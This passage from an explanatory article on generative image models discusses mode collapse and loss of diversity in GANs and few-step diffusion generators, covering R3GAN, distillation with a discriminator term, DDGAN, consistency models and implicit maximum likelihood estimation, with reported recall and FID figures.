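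Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on text-to-image generation or on larger ImageNet images, where Hyun and colleagues later succeeded with a similar loss. However, when Lin and colleagues trained R3GAN on two simple synthetic datasets in 2026, they found that many noise vectors still produced nearly the same output. The relativistic loss has no term that penalises this while the discriminator is fixed.

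### Generators that need only a few steps

Adversarial training is also used to speed up diffusion models, which normally need many steps to make an image or a video. A common approach is distillation, in which a student network learns to do in a few steps what a teacher does in many. The student's loss often includes a discriminator's score.

How this affects the best response depends on the rest of the loss. In a constructed example, the outputs are numbers, and T(z) is the teacher's output for the noise z. The student pays λ(G(z) − T(z))² for departing from the teacher and k(G(z) − m)² for departing from m, the output that the discriminator scores highest. Its best response is

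G(z) = (λT(z) + km) / (λ + k).

The student keeps a fraction λ/(λ + k) of the teacher's spread, which is half when the weights are equal. The discriminator still pulls every output towards one point, m, but the first term keeps the outputs apart by pulling each one towards the teacher's. Without that term, the student would collapse to m.

*One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that one-step versions of diffusion models consistently lose coverage. It cites an earlier distillation method whose developers saw diversity drop when they reduced a multi-step teacher to a one-step student, and other work in which both quality and diversity declined with fewer steps.

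A denoising diffusion GAN (DDGAN) divides generation into a few large denoising steps and trains the generator for each step against a discriminator, without a teacher. Since the generator receives a partly noisy image, its best response can produce a different output for each one. This should limit collapse in the later steps, where the input already shows much of the image. It offers less protection in the first step, which starts from almost pure noise.

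The evidence on DDGAN is mixed. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, DDGAN covers all 1,000 Stacked MNIST combinations. But on CelebA-HQ faces, *One Pass Is Not Enough* measured its recall at 0.205, compared with 0.362 for the GAN StyleSwin.

A fast generator can have low coverage even without a discriminator. Consistency models can generate an image in one step and don't need adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, one trained from scratch had lower recall than StyleGAN-XL, while a distilled one reached 0.560. Inductive moment matching, a one-step method from 2025, reached 0.593, not far below EDM.

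The main method in *One Pass Is Not Enough*, implicit maximum likelihood estimation, also makes images in one step but has no discriminator. It generates a large pool of images, finds the one closest to each training image, and trains the generator to bring each match closer. Every training image contributes to the loss, so a generator with a single output would be penalized for that output's distance from most of them. On CIFAR-10, the method reached a recall of 0.773 with the paper's new mapping network, though its FID of 3.97 was worse than StyleGAN-XL's 1.86. The search for the closest images takes longer as the dataset grows, and the computation it requires kept the method from being tested on ImageNet.
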